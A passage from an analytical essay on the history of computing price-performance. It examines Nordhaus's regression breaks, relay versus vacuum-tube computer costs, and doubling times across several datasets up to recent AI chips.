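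The standard errors are probably too small as well. An ordinary regression treats the machines as independent, but many of them shared a manufacturer, a design or a pricing policy. If the 235 machines contain only as much information as 60 unrelated ones, the standard errors double. The t-statistics for 1945 and 1985 then fall to 3.4 and 3.2, which are still significant, and the one for 1975 falls below 1. The two large breaks would remain significant until the sample contained only as much information as about 20 unrelated machines.

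A change in the mix of machines is harder to rule out, and it makes the 1985 break look larger than it was. Correcting for the probable shortage of small computers in the sample would raise the growth rate for 1975 to 1985 to about 30 percent a year. Among personal computers alone, from the PC/AT of 1985 to the Dell of 2000, real price-performance grew by about 61 percent a year. On those figures, growth sped up by about 30 percentage points rather than 53.

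### A jump or a change of slope

In the 1940s, the cost of computation could have dropped once, started falling faster, or both. A regression could separate these effects with an extra term that is zero before 1945 and one afterwards. Nordhaus did not include this term, so any sudden drop makes the slope for 1945 to 1955 too steep.

His 2002 appendix allows a rough comparison of relay and vacuum-tube computers, because some inventors were still building the first kind while others had moved to the second. The table gives the cost per unit of computing power in 1996 dollars, including operating costs.

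| Relay computer | Cost | Vacuum-tube computer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuse Z3, 1941 | $1,360 | Atanasoff-Berry Computer, 1942 | $322 |
| Harvard Mark I, 1944 | $15,200 | ENIAC, 1946 | $65 |
| Harvard Mark II, 1948 | $4,100 | IBM 604, 1948 | $15 |
| Zuse Z5, 1952 | $714 | ORDVAC, 1952 | $10 |

The drop in the cost of computation that marks a new period came with electronics, not with relay computers. The seven relay computers that Nordhaus listed for 1939 to 1948 average about $7,100 (a geometric mean), compared with $5,040 for a typical calculator of 1940. They could follow a program, which made them more useful, but their arithmetic was no cheaper.

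Relay computers also improved slowly. From Konrad Zuse's Z3 to his Z5, the cost of computation fell by about 6 percent a year. From ENIAC to the IBM 704 of 1956, both vacuum-tube machines, it fell by about 30 percent a year. The difference suggests that electronics made the cost fall faster as well as lowering it, though two pairs of machines are too few to establish a rate.

The share of the gain that came from the jump from mechanical to electronic computing depends on the speed index. The 2002 appendix rates ENIAC as fast as 40,000 clerks, which makes computation on it 55 times cheaper than on a Burroughs adding machine of 1905. Cost then fell another 52-fold by the IBM 7090 of 1959, so price-performance doubled every 2.3 years. Knight's index rates ENIAC as fast as only about 2,700 clerks, which reduces the jump to about fourfold and shortens the subsequent doubling time to 1.4 years.

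On either index, the rate at which cost fell changed. Cost fell by 42.5 percent a year from 1955 to 1965, well after any one-time drop at the end of the war. If there had been only a one-time drop, cost would have gone back to falling by less than 1 percent a year. Even addition speed per dollar, the measure least favourable to the later machines, doubled every 4.5 years between ENIAC and the 7090.

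### Periods and technologies

The switch to electronics changed the rate of progress, but later changes of hardware mostly did not, which suggests that the periods do not each correspond to a technology. The regression shows no clear change of rate in 1955 or 1965, although transistors and then integrated circuits came into use in the years that followed. Nordhaus described progress after the switch to electronics as virtually unbroken from one technology to the next.

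Microprocessors fit the idea even less well. They went on sale in 1971, just before the slowest postwar decade in the regression. Progress accelerated in the 1980s, when microprocessors were more than ten years old, as personal computers spread and processor designs improved. Nordhaus pointed out that the gains of the three decades before 2006 came from one basic technology, the stored-program computer built around descendants of Intel's first microprocessor. The rate of progress varied more than threefold over those decades.

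This also fits poorly with Kurzweil's theory of successive S-curves. Changes in what people bought and how companies competed seem to have mattered as much as changes in the type of switch.

### Doubling times in the different datasets

Moravec's own figures also suggest that the growth rate changed in steps. He estimated a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, so the doubling time fell from four years to two. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put the doubling time at two years in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. A constant rate over three decades is hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration.

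Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, then a tenfold gain every 3.5 years. The table compares these series with Muehlhauser and Rieber's data for MIRI and with the newer estimates for chips. All figures are years per doubling of price-performance, except Moravec's prewar figure, which is for speed alone.

| Period | Nordhaus, 2007 | Nordhaus, 2002 | Other datasets |
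|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to about 1940 | 115 | No improvement | Moravec 4; MIRI 6 |
| 1945–1960 | 1.5, then 1.6 from 1955 | 1.4, then 1.5 from 1950 | Moravec 2 |
| 1960–1975 | 1.6, then 1.9 from 1965 | 2.6, then 2.7 from 1970 | Moravec 2 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 2.7, then 1.3 from 1980 | Moravec 2, then 1.5 from 1980 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.3, then 1.2 from 1990 | Moravec 1.5, then about 1 |
| 1995–2005 | 1.1 | 1.2 (to 2001) | Sandberg and Bostrom 1.1; MIRI 1.2 (2000–2014); Coyle and Hampton, CPUs 1.5 (from 2000) |
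| 2005–2015 | – | – | Coyle and Hampton, CPUs 3.4 and GPUs 2.1 (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | – | – | Coyle and Hampton, CPUs 21, or 8 without floating-point speed, and GPUs 3.7 |
| 2022–2026 | – | – | Epoch AI, AI chips 1.7 (2023–2025) |

No series of purchase prices yet covers 2026. Price-performance on Amazon's cloud servers, which mostly use central processors, doubled only every five to seven years between 2015 and 2025.

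Every dataset that reaches back far enough has a break in the 1940s. The postwar doubling time is half the prewar doubling time in Moravec's figures, about a quarter in MIRI's, and a far smaller fraction in Nordhaus's. These series share many machines, but Nordhaus's own research on the early ones made the break sharper, so this is the best-supported boundary between periods.

Both of Nordhaus's versions and Moravec's estimates also show an acceleration in the 1980s, and Sandberg and Bostrom find one too, though probably somewhat later. Their sources overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison limited to personal computers supports the faster rate after 1985 but can't date its start. The evidence can place the boundary only somewhere between 1980 and 1990.

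The evidence is weaker for the slowdown that came before it. Nordhaus dates its start to 1960 or 1975, depending on the version, and Moravec's figures show no slowdown. Mainframe price indexes, which don't rely on the same speed ratings, support slow progress in the mid-1970s but not a twenty-year slowdown.

For central processors, Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 as a possible break because Dennard scaling had failed by about then. Their two measures of total throughput improve more slowly after that date, with t-statistics above 4. They chose 2015 mainly to space the breaks evenly. Both central processors and GPUs improved more slowly after 2015, but the data could also fit a break a few years earlier or later.

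MIRI's series conflicts with the slowdown of 2005. AI Impacts read it as a tenfold gain every four years from 2000 to 2014, about 3,000-fold in total. Coyle and Hampton's average rates imply a gain of only about 60-fold over the same years. AI Impacts noted that MIRI's data drop sharply in the last few years, so the long average may hide a late slowdown, but that can't explain a 50-fold difference in the total gain. MIRI's series measures speed in MIPS, while Coyle and Hampton's uses SPEC's tests. SPEC times whole programs, so it is the better guide to how much faster computers became in use.

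The most recent boundary is as much between types of hardware as between dates. Since 2023, AI chips have improved several times faster than cloud servers built on central processors, but three years of data is not enough to show whether a new period has begun.
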